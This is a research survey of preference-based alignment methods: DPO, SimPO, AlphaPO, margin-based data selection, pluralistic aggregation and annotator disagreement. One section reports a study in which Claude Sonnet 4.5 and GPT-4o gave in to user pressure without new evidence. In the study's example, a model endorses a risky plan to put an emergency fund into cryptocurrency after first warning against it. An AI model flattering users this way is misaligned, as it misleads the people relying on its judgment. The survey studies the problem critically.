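DPO on each group's own pairs made the agents near-opposites, although the people differed only moderately. These pairs have hard labels, so no finite margin fits best, and they come only from disputed tweets. An agent whose group usually answers no to those tweets can satisfy most of its pairs by answering no to everything. Raising $\beta$ to strengthen the pull towards the reference model did not correct the exaggeration. Adding pairs from tweets on which the groups agreed did, presumably because all the agents then had to answer yes to tweets that everyone found sexist.

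The team's majority vote can hide this failure. In the Spanish version of the test with the same base model, GPT-4.1 mini, DPO left one agent answering no for every tweet and another answering yes for 99.7%. Their votes cancelled out, so the middle agent decided almost every case. The team still scored higher than with any other training method tested in that setting.

The groups may be less meaningful than the agents' accuracy suggests. Each annotator saw only about 57 tweets, and different sets of annotators saw different tweets, so a high rate of yes answers may partly reflect which tweets were seen. Mohammadi and colleagues also point out that the "majority" of an outer group was often one person. They tested only a yes-or-no task, which is much simpler than writing an answer.

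### When the model has to decide

A moderation system must remove a comment or leave it up, and a chat model must answer a dangerous request or refuse. When annotators disagree, neither can match all of their judgments, so keeping the disagreement in the model may seem only to postpone the decision.

Gordon and colleagues reply that a majority vote also determines whose views prevail, but without anyone explicitly choosing. With a jury, the designer has to make that choice openly. Wu and Bodhwani similarly separate describing what people prefer from deciding how a system should act on it.

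The decision still needs a rule. Sorensen and colleagues suggest giving each juror a score $u_i$ for a response and combining the $n$ scores with a welfare function such as

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the average, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the lowest score. Suppose the four annotators score the short necklace answer 8, 8, 8 and 2, and the long one 5, 5, 5 and 7. The short answer wins on average, by 6.5 to 5.5. If only the lowest score counts, the long one wins by 5 to 2. Modelling the jurors shows the result of each rule, but someone still has to choose the rule, and the scores have to mean the same thing for each juror.

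Mohammadi and colleagues would send a tweet to a human when their agents disagree. In the version with the highest team accuracy, the agents disagreed on 44% of the English test tweets, which would leave moderators with a lot of work. A chat model can instead present several answers or ask what the user wants. This works for questions about necklaces and car-free streets, but when a user asks for dangerous instructions, the model still has to either give them or withhold them.

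### Personalisation and flattery

Another way to respect different preferences is to give each user a different answer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts this personalisation as a kind of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it separately, because predicting one user's preferences doesn't show that a system represents disagreement among many people.

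A model could pass a test of distributional pluralism by agreeing with every user. If 70% of users support a policy, 70% of the model's answers will support it, as in the population, but no user will encounter the other view. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that pluralism therefore also requires a model to point out conflicts between values within a conversation and to change its position only for a reason.

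The paper uses 198 two-turn conversations written for it about health, money, politics, relationships, work and disputed facts. In each, the user makes a claim, then presses the model to agree without offering new evidence. In the paper's worked example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model warns against it, then endorses the plan when the user insists. Three outside annotators coded Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses to all the conversations and GPT-4o's responses to 100 of them.

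| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view (%) | 73.2 | 81.4 |
| Changes of position made for a reason (%) | 18.4 | 11.2 |
| Changes of position that simply gave in (%) | 49.1 | 62.3 |
| Average repair score (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The repair score multiplies three ratings: whether the model describes its view as only one perspective, whether it names the conflict, and whether it has a good reason for changing or keeping its position. If any of these is missing, the score is zero. In one prompt, a parent claims that vaccines cause autism. A model that firmly corrects the parent with evidence still scores zero if it doesn't describe its own view as partial. Averaging the three ratings instead raises Claude's score to 0.34.

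Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study illustrative because it is small, covers only two models and uses conversations they wrote themselves. It applies pressure as a stress test, so the rates don't show how often models give in during ordinary use. The GPT-4o results have no confidence intervals. The researchers also acknowledge that their idea of a good reason reflects academic standards of evidence, which other people may not share.

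Annotators counted unclear cases as giving in, which probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they were. This rule also makes the paper's rates of principled revision lower bounds, although the paper at one point calls them upper bounds. In a third of the conversations the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards the user was not always a mistake. Even so, the study shows that a model can adapt to users a great deal while doing little to keep disagreement visible.

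Supporters of pluralism can answer that flattery fails by their own standard, because it removes disagreement from the conversation. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose rewarding models for revising their positions only when they get new evidence or arguments. They did not train a model this way, and they warn that training directly on their score could produce empty phrases such as "some say X, others say Y".

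### Dissent that is only error

Preserving every dissenting vote would also preserve mistakes. If one annotator prefers the Sieve of Eratosthenes as an algorithm for finding a generator, a model should not present that error as an alternative point of view. The jury and cluster methods have no direct way to separate mistakes from real disagreement. An annotator who often labels text as sexist out of carelessness would join the same group as one with a strict view of sexism, and the group's agent would learn from both.

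Sorensen and colleagues respond by distinguishing correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if nearly everyone agrees with it. Overton pluralism applies where no correct answer exists. To count as reasonable, an answer needs some evidence, even if inconclusive, or the support of a substantial part of the population. Unlike the Sieve of Eratosthenes, both necklace answers meet this standard.

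A support threshold removes rare views along with errors, though. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group whose members choose three answers at rates of 70%, 20% and 10%. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% misplaces only a tenth of the probability but omits the view of one person in ten. They recommend asking people from the relevant group which views they consider defensible, and recording any disagreement about this as well. This would help separate rare opinions from mistakes, which annotators are unlikely to defend.

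## Whether larger margins teach models better

Many researchers use the margin to decide which pairs to train on. Some argue that pairs with large margins have reliable labels and give the model a clear signal. Others argue that a model learns finer distinctions only from pairs with small margins, whose responses are similar in quality. The two sides often measure different margins, so both can be right about the same pair.

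### The reward model's margin and the policy's margin

The policy should learn the most from a pair when the reward model's margin is large, meaning one response is probably much better, but the policy's own margin is still small.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two margins in one score:

$$M = |r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)| - |\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)|$$

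Here $r$ is the reward model's reward and $\hat r$ is the policy's. In the DPO derivation, the two margins are equal under the best policy, so the difference between them estimates how much the policy still has to learn. Huang and colleagues call the score "alignment potential".

The absolute values matter when the policy ranks the two answers in the opposite order from the label. In one pair from their data, the reward model's margin favored a wrong answer by 6.2, while the policy's margin favored the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting the margins with their signs gives 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so a developer using that difference would select this mislabeled pair. With absolute values the score is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

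| Reward model's margin | Policy's margin | Difference with signs | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | −3 | 6 | 0 |

The score favours pairs on which the policy has no strong preference. It is low both for pairs the policy has already learned and for pairs it confidently gets wrong. This protects training from bad labels, but if the policy strongly prefers a harmful answer, the pair that would correct it also gets a low score.

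Huang and colleagues tested the score on about 60,000 pairs whose responses came from the models to be trained. They kept the 40% with the highest scores and trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with SimPO. Compared with a random 40%, the selected pairs raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 and 6.2 points for the two models, and the win rate on Arena-Hard by 4.7 and 7.1 points. On Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the trained model's answers to 500 difficult requests with GPT-4's, without correcting for length.

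Selecting pairs with the largest reward-model margin or the smallest policy margin also helped, though less. This supports both the view that large margins teach better and the view that small ones do, provided that the first refers to the reward model's margin and the second to the policy's.

In another experiment, language models rewrote the prompts to create new data, and selecting pairs by alignment potential instead of the reward model's margin alone helped the Llama model more than the Gemma model. Adding 10,000 pairs selected by alignment potential to SimPO training gave the Llama model a win rate of 43.8%, compared with 41.1% for pairs selected by the reward model's margin. The Gemma model's win rates were 66.9% and 66.8%.

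The theory behind the score is also looser than the formula suggests. Huang and colleagues use SimPO's reward because DPO's margins all start at zero, but the equality of margins holds for DPO's reward. They prove that training on the pairs with the largest gaps is more than twice as fast as random selection. However, the proof uses the absolute difference between the signed margins, which would give the highest priority to the pair in the bottom row of the table.

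### Close pairs and middling pairs

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin as the gap between the scores that language models gave the two responses in each UltraFeedback pair. They drew 5,000 pairs from each of three gap ranges and trained Llama 3 8B on each set with DPO. The model scored highest on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the pairs with the largest gaps and lowest after training on those with the smallest.

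However, large gaps tend to come with better preferred responses. UltraFeedback's scores run from 1 to 10, so a pair with a gap of 6 must have a preferred response that scores at least 7, while a pair with a gap of 0.5 may contain two bad answers. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of better preferred responses.

Pang and colleagues argue that close pairs are still useful when trained with a different loss. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the pairs in order from the largest gap to the smallest. It stops at a gap of 0.5 and uses the remaining 7,387 pairs for supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

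MixDPO raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% under DPO to 14.4%, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.17, but its Arena-Hard win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. For Mistral 7B, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 5.1% to 7.7% and the Arena-Hard result hardly changed. The method also depends heavily on the cutoff between DPO and fine-tuning. When Pang and colleagues raised it to 1.5, about half of the data moved to fine-tuning and the Llama model's win rate fell to 3.8%, roughly its level before preference training.

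Supervised fine-tuning ignores the rejected response, so these gains show that the preferred answers were worth imitating, not that the model learned from the preference between two close answers. Fine-tuning on the rejected answers would test this, because they are less than half a point worse and should work almost as well.

A study from October 2025 finds that the most useful pairs lie in the middle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimate how a small training step on one pair would change the loss on other pairs. Their estimate, called influence, is the dot product of two gradients:

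$$\text{influence}(d) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(d)$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the loss on the pair $d$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on a validation set. A positive value means training on the pair should also lower the validation loss.

Zhang and colleagues computed this for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using 3,000 others for validation, and divided the 5,000 into three equal groups, from lowest to highest. They then continued training small Qwen and Llama models on each group and tested them on 300 further pairs. Training on the lowest group raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero. With the highest group, the test loss fell at first and then rose. Only the middle group lowered the test loss steadily. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the highest group makes the model overfit, because the validation pairs represent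 people's preferences imperfectly.

Influence is too slow to compute for a full dataset. For these 5,000 pairs it took about ten hours with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate it with two faster measures, the policy's margin and the difference between the policy's loss on a pair and the loss of a version of the policy trained on the validation set. They keep the pairs that fall in the middle range of both.

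For Llama 3.1 8B, training on 64% of the pairs selected this way raised the average win rate over the fine-tuned starting model from 77.8% to 86.6% across four test sets. Selection by alignment potential reached 80.2%. For Qwen3 8B, the two methods were nearly equal, at 68.7% and 68.1%. (The paper's headline improvement of 13.58% over training on all the data is a relative increase, so the gain in percentage points is smaller.)

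Both selection rules tend to leave out pairs that the policy has already learned and pairs on which it strongly contradicts the label. Zhang and colleagues also found that the pairs they selected differed from model to model, with more overlap within the Pythia family than between families. A pair can help one model and harm another, so there may be no single best margin for a whole dataset.

### The Donkey experiment

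The strongest case for small margins comes from Donkey, a dataset Yin and Shi (2026) built in *From Individual to Common* so that both responses in every pair are good. A small Gemma model wrote open-ended prompts, such as requests for creative writing, and GPT-4o answered each one twice. Yin and Shi removed identical answers and checked a sample for factual errors, leaving 10,000 pairs.

Donkey's responses have a quality score of 9.33 out of 10, with an average gap of 1.20 between preferred and rejected responses. A sample of open-ended UltraFeedback pairs scores 8.64, with a gap of 5.51. These quality scores are presumably for the preferred responses, which would put the rejected ones at about 8.1 for Donkey and 3.1 for UltraFeedback. If 8.64 were instead the average of both responses, UltraFeedback's preferred ones would score above 10.

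Two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, each chose the preferred response in every pair. Reward models agree on 80% to 90% of pairs in datasets with clear differences in quality, but these two agreed on only 63% of pairs in Donkey. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

Yin and Shi trained Gemma 2 2B with SimPO on different versions of the data. In the table, DPO-Mix is a public collection of highly rated responses, and Math500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems. The judge is Qwen2 72B.

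| Training data | Pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.69 | 47.5 | 19.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 40.13 | 41.9 | 6.6 |
| DPO-Mix | 7,000 | 43.01 | 38.2 | 7.2 |
| Donkey, random labels | 10,000 | 43.01 | 49.7 | 18.0 |
| Donkey, ArmoRM labels | 10,000 | 49.29 | 60.0 | 21.8 |
| Donkey, Skywork labels | 10,000 | 48.20 | 64.6 | 21.4 |
| Donkey, labels on which both agree | 6,000 | 52.21 | 59.5 | 21.4 |

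Even with random labels, Donkey beat UltraFeedback on all three tests. Random labels contain no preference, so much of Donkey's advantage must come from something other than its preference labels, such as its prompts, its newer and better responses, or how each dataset suited the training settings. The comparison with UltraFeedback is therefore weak evidence about the effect of margins.

Comparing random labels with real ones is more informative because the responses are the same. Skywork's labels added 5.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 14.9 on Arena-Hard. When Yin and Shi reversed the labels that both reward models agreed on, the model did worse than before training. A model can therefore learn from preferences between answers of similar quality, which is a reason not to remove every close pair.

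In another experiment, Yin and Shi varied the size of the gap. They kept Donkey's prompts and paired GPT-4o's answers with those of a weak 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They also drew 10,000 pairs from each of two parts of UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey, labels on which both agree | 1.20 | 52.20 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o and weak Llama answers | 5.48 | 52.40 | 16.8 |
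| Two weak Llama answers | 4.80 | 43.29 | 16.6 |
| UltraFeedback, open-ended | 5.51 | 53.20 | 12.8 |
| UltraFeedback, with checkable answers | 5.43 | 43.85 | 14.0 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the small gap had no advantage. Pairing GPT-4o's answers with weak ones worked as well as pairing them with each other, and open-ended UltraFeedback pairs did slightly better. Training on 10,000 of UltraFeedback's open-ended pairs also gave a win rate 13 points higher than training on all 60,000 pairs, which casts doubt on the poor result for the full dataset.

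Training on pairs with the small gap gave better results on mathematics. The 4.6-point difference between Donkey and the pairs with weak Llama answers is suggestive, but with 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The UltraFeedback results are further from Donkey's, but the UltraFeedback pairs also differ in their prompts and responses.

### Labels on which two reward models agree

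Yin and Shi call preference labels "consensus" when two judge models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, agree on them. No human annotator labelled a pair or judged an answer.

The shared labels gave 52.21% on AlpacaEval 2 from about 6,000 pairs, compared with 48.20% from Skywork's labels on all 10,000. On Arena-Hard, Skywork's labels did better, with 64.6% compared with 59.5%. Length may explain part of this reversal, because the model trained on Skywork's labels wrote longer answers, averaging 2,792 compared with 2,427, and only AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length.

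The result on AlpacaEval 2 also depends on the judge. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced Qwen2 72B as judge, Skywork's labels led by 52.8% to 51.4%. The four-point lead for shared labels is therefore weak evidence that they produce a better model.

Shared labels look better when the amount of data is equal. Training on 6,000 pairs selected by Skywork's rankings alone gave 47.15% on AlpacaEval 2 and 57.1% on Arena-Hard, while ArmoRM's rankings gave 49.80% and 54.1%. The shared labels beat both on both tests, so agreement between the two reward models does seem to help in choosing a small dataset.

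Yin and Shi also trained on all the pairs, but randomly labelled those on which the two reward models disagreed. This gave 51.23% and 58.0%, an average of 54.6%. Using ArmoRM's labels for every pair gave almost the same average, so its judgements on the disputed pairs added almost nothing overall. Skywork's judgements on those pairs raised the Arena-Hard result by 6.6 points but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result by 3.0.

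Agreement with a strong reward model also does not reliably predict which labels will work. Two small general-purpose models agreed with Skywork on only 53% and 58% of Donkey's pairs. Yet training on one of these models' labels gave 54.77% on AlpacaEval 2, a higher score than training on the shared labels gave. That model may have favoured the same stylistic features as the judge.

Requiring a third judge to agree cut the data to 4,000 pairs and lowered the win rate to 50.79%. Requiring a fourth as well cut the data to 3,000 pairs and lowered the win rate to 46.70%. The smaller dataset could account for the decline, so the stricter labels might still be better. Skywork's labels gave a win rate of only 39.88% with 2,000 pairs.

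The method also worked on other models. On Qwen2.5 7B, the shared labels raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 36.1% to 43.0% and the Math500 score from 72.0% to 75.0%. Yin and Shi note that the benefits may not carry over to much larger models.

### How a margin can grow while the model gets worse

Choosing pairs that already have large margins is different from training the model to widen them. Ru and colleagues found with RMO that pushing harder for wider margins raised the win rate only up to a point. One reason is that a margin compares only two responses and doesn't cover anything else the model might write.

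Suppose a user asks for dangerous instructions. Before training, the model gives a polite refusal 45% of the time, a curt refusal 45% of the time and the instructions 10% of the time. Annotators prefer the polite refusal to the curt one.

| Response | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (preferred) | 45 | 20 |
| Curt refusal (rejected) | 45 | 2 |
| Dangerous instructions | 10 | 78 |

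The polite refusal is now ten times as likely as the curt one. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's margin has grown from 0 to log 10, or 2.3, and its loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.10. The model has improved by the measure DPO optimises, but it now refuses 22% of the time instead of 90%.

Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the preferred response's probability. *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) credits *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) with analyzing it in detail. When both responses lose probability, other responses gain it. This is harmless if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, such as another polite refusal in different words. If they are bad, *Unintentional Unalignment* calls the displacement catastrophic.

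Displacement happens because the two responses share the same model parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so it raises the preferred response's probability only if

$$\|g_w\|^2 > g_w \cdot g_l$$

For example, if $g_w = (1, 1)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, the step is along $g_w - g_l = (-1, 0)$. A unit step lowers the preferred response's log-probability by 1 and the rejected one's by 2, so the log-probability margin grows by 1 even though both responses become less likely.

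Pang and colleagues argue that close pairs harm DPO because similar responses have similar gradients. However, their scores measure quality, not similarity, so two very different answers can have the same score, and a single serious error can give two nearly identical answers different scores.

Gupta and colleagues also cite a proof by Fisch and colleagues that some policies minimise the DPO loss while giving almost no probability to any preferred response in the data. In the refusal example, if the polite refusal had a probability of one in a million and the curt one had a probability of one in a trillion, the margin would be 13.8 and the loss close to zero.

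The average margin can also grow while the model gets worse on some pairs. Suppose two test pairs each have a margin of 1, for an average loss of 0.31, and training changes the margins to 6 and −2. The average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 1.06, and the model now ranks the second pair in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern with their highest-influence pairs, where the average test margin kept growing after the test loss had begun to rise.

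### Changing the shape of the reward

AlphaPO tries to control displacement by changing how SimPO turns probability into reward. Let $c$ be a response's average log-probability per token with the sign reversed, so that a less likely response has a larger $c$. The reward is

$$r_\alpha = \beta\,\frac{1 - e^{\alpha c}}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the reward becomes $-\beta c$, the same as SimPO's. The reward's slope with respect to the average log-probability is $\beta e^{\alpha c}$, so a positive $\alpha$ makes the reward more sensitive to changes in the log-probability of unlikely responses.

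The table shows how this changes training on a pair with average log-probabilities of −1 and −2, with $\beta = 1$ and no target margin. It gives the upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the rejected one.

| $\alpha$ | Wrong order: preferred up, rejected down | Right order: preferred up, rejected down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (SimPO) | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.27, 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 1.34, 1.04 | 0.24, 0.31 |
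| 1 | 7.32, 2.69 | 0.03, 0.07 |

If the model ranks a pair wrongly, a positive $\alpha$ raises the preferred response more than it lowers the rejected one. Once the model ranks the pair correctly, the push on the preferred response weakens, and at $\alpha = 1$ training on the pair almost stops. This limits how far the margin grows. It also means that a mislabelled pair gets a much stronger push while the model's ranking still contradicts the label.

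With labels from the reward model PairRM, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 45.4% when trained with AlphaPO and 42.1% with SimPO. With labels from ArmoRM, the difference was smaller, at 53.0% for AlphaPO and 51.7% for SimPO. Gemma 2 9B scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2 with AlphaPO than with SimPO, but its win rate on Arena-Hard was 57.7% with AlphaPO and 60.7% with DPO.

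A slightly positive $\alpha$ worked best. Large positive or negative values kept the margins small and reduced displacement further, but lowered the win rate. Gupta and colleagues conclude that some displacement is useful, and cite earlier evidence that a modest fall in the probability of the training responses makes a model's output more varied. When they increased SimPO's target margin within AlphaPO, the win rate rose and then fell, and the answers became longer.

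### Satisfying DPO while preferring the rejected response

Because DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, a policy can have a positive DPO margin and still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, work out when this happens.

Let $\delta$ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. If $\Delta r$ is the true difference in reward, the best policy under the RLHF objective has

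$$\delta^* = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

Suppose $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -5$, $\Delta r = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Then $\delta^* = -2$, so the best policy still gives the rejected response about seven times the probability of the preferred one. Yang and colleagues use the term "undesirable solution space" for the policies between the reference model and an even split, where $\delta_{\text{ref}} < \delta < 0$. Any policy there has a positive DPO margin but still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one.

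This problem comes from the objective that DPO and RLHF share, although Yang and colleagues present it as a case where the two methods' objectives differ. The formula describes the best RLHF policy, and DPO has the same optimum if the labels occur in the proportions that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also prefers the rejected response here, as a compromise between reward and staying close to the reference model.

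With one hard label for each pair, DPO always pushes the model towards the right order, although the push can become very weak. When the model gives both responses equal probability, the pair's weight is $\sigma(\beta\,\delta_{\text{ref}})$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.38 for $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -5$, still a strong push, but only 0.007 for $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -50$. The weak push is a concern when one response is much longer than the other, because $\delta$ can then easily reach −50.

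Yang and colleagues' solution is to add a positive target margin to the DPO loss:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

As printed, this formula is hard to use with whole responses. The short necklace answer has a log-probability of −53, which is a probability of about $10^{-23}$, and the reciprocal of that is about $10^{23}$. For the long answer, the reciprocal is about $10^{155}$. No single $\gamma$ gives sensible targets for both, so the trained version presumably uses some form of normalised probability.

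A second, simpler version requires $\delta$ to reach a set minimum for every pair. This amounts to replacing DPO's hidden target $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ with the minimum wherever $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is lower. It prevents the policy from ending up favoring the rejected response, but it also makes the policy follow every label, including mistaken ones.

In tests on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the method with the reciprocal target had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO, with confidence intervals of about plus or minus two points. These gains are modest, and they don't show how many pairs had been stuck in the undesirable region. The mismatch that Meng and colleagues measured between DPO's rewards and the trained model's own probabilities is better evidence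 that the problem is common.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies isolates the effect of the gap. A developer can't change the gap between two responses without changing the quality of at least one of them, so a fair test needs two series of pairs, one that keeps the preferred response fixed while the rejected responses get worse, and one that keeps the rejected response fixed while the preferred responses get better. Widening the gap should have a similar effect in both series if the gap itself matters, but a much larger effect in the second if models mainly benefit from good text.

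The prompts, number of pairs and response lengths should be the same throughout. Each set of pairs also needs a version with random labels, as in the Donkey experiment, to distinguish what the model learns from the preferences and what it gains from the responses themselves. Researchers would then keep the pairs fixed and repeat the training with different target margins, recording both the margin and the probability of the preferred response. That would separate the effect of choosing pairs with large margins from the effect of widening the margins during training.

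Several people should label each pair, and other people should compare the trained models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. With about 2,500 comparisons, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of one percentage point. Repeated training runs would show how much of a difference between the models is due to chance.

The largest model trained in these studies has 9 billion parameters. A larger model may already tell good answers from bad ones, leaving it little to learn from pairs with large margins. Close pairs could then become more useful, but only if people agree on the better response often enough for the model to learn a consistent distinction from their labels.

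## Whether disagreement is noise, and what wider margins do to it

Annotators often disagree about which response is better. If the dissenting labels are mistakes, training should ignore them. But if annotators want different things, a model that learns a large margin from their divided votes overstates how much they agree.

### How often annotators disagree

Public preference datasets used to come with one label per pair, either because only one person had judged it or because the developers had merged several judgments. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues worked with the creators of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to release the individual labels behind both datasets.

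HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs of responses, and three to five people score each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues count a one-point difference between the two responses as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. The standard release leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, so developers who use it don't train on them.

Annotators had diverging preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Zhang and colleagues also report a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 means people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 means they always agree.

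These rates alone don't show that people want different things. Suppose every MultiPref pair had a right answer, nobody chose a tie, and each annotator independently chose wrongly 12% of the time. All four would then agree on 60% of pairs and split on the other 40%, which is close to the observed rate. Such errors would divide only one in six of the split pairs evenly and the rest three to one, so checking the individual votes could test this explanation.

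Slips are a less natural explanation when annotators disagree strongly. On 74 of the 500 MultiPref test pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred one response and at least one other annotator significantly preferred the other. For a slip to cause this, someone would have to choose the wrong response and also rate it as much better.

### Why they disagree

Zhang and colleagues read 100 split pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three of them then used these categories to code 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

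| What the annotators differed over | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| How to read an unclear request | 20 | 22 |
| Amount of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16 | 0 |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4 | 4 |
| Whether to answer or refuse | 5 | 4 |
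| Which of two refusals is better | 20 | 0 |
| Errors in a response | 14 | 24 |

Disagreement over one pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most disagreements, and that factors such as detail, technical level and unclear requests influence more than 75% of them.

The last row covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or considered minor. It can't include annotators' own errors, such as clicking the wrong button or reading only the first paragraph, because those can't be seen in the text. Two responses also nearly always differ in length or layout, so a coder can usually attribute a split vote to taste. Applying the same coding to pairs on which annotators agreed would show whether these differences are more common when annotators disagree.

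*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompts that have several correct answers from responses that are hard to tell apart. Annotators can disagree in either case. When two responses are nearly identical, their choice may be close to random, but people may care a great deal which of two correct answers they get.

### How reward models treat split votes

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models can distinguish pairs that split annotators from pairs they agreed on. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with the Bradley–Terry loss, once on majority labels and once on every annotator's vote as a separate example. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher.

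| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

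On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about pairs on which annotators disagreed than about pairs on which they agreed. Training on all votes made the model less confident, but about equally so on both kinds of pair, so it did not teach the model which questions divide people.

The models were less confident about ties. They treated split pairs more like clear preferences than like ties, which suggests that many split votes come from visible differences that appeal to different people rather than from responses being almost equally good. If RMO's proxy model behaves the same way, its filter for small margins will remove many ties but leave most of the split pairs in the data.

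Pan and colleagues also measured how well a small reward margin identifies disagreement. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance of ranking a random split pair as more divided than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored 0.458 and 0.438 on MultiPref and just under 0.5 on HelpSteer2. Nemotron 70B, a large public reward model, scored 0.400 on MultiPref.

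Even the untrained model in Pan and colleagues' tests did better, scoring 0.726 on 400 MultiPref pairs. How well a single margin detects split pairs may therefore depend on the model and the choice of test pairs.

### Rewards with a spread

An ordinary reward model can't separate a mild preference that everyone shares from strong preferences in opposite directions if both lead to the same margin. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each response a distribution of rewards, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. The difference between the rewards of responses A and B then follows a normal distribution:

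$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho s_A s_B\right)$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for annotators judging similar responses similarly. During training, $\rho$ is set to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training fits the predicted share of each label to the actual share among annotators.

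Suppose A's mean reward is 1 higher than B's and $\rho$ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 76% of annotators will prefer A, 22% will call a tie and 2% will prefer B. If both are 2, the figures are 57%, 13% and 30%. Annotators disagree much more in the second case, although the gap between the means is the same.

The method identifies split pairs by a small gap between the means and large standard deviations. This raised the AUROC on MultiPref from 0.458 to 0.615 with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. An earlier version of the idea, which ignored ties and the strength of preferences, was only 53% accurate, so these details in the labels seem to matter.

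For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict how many annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. The model treats a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely. Its AUROC was 0.648, compared with 0.582 for the method above, but it was about 2.5 percentage points less accurate at predicting preferences.

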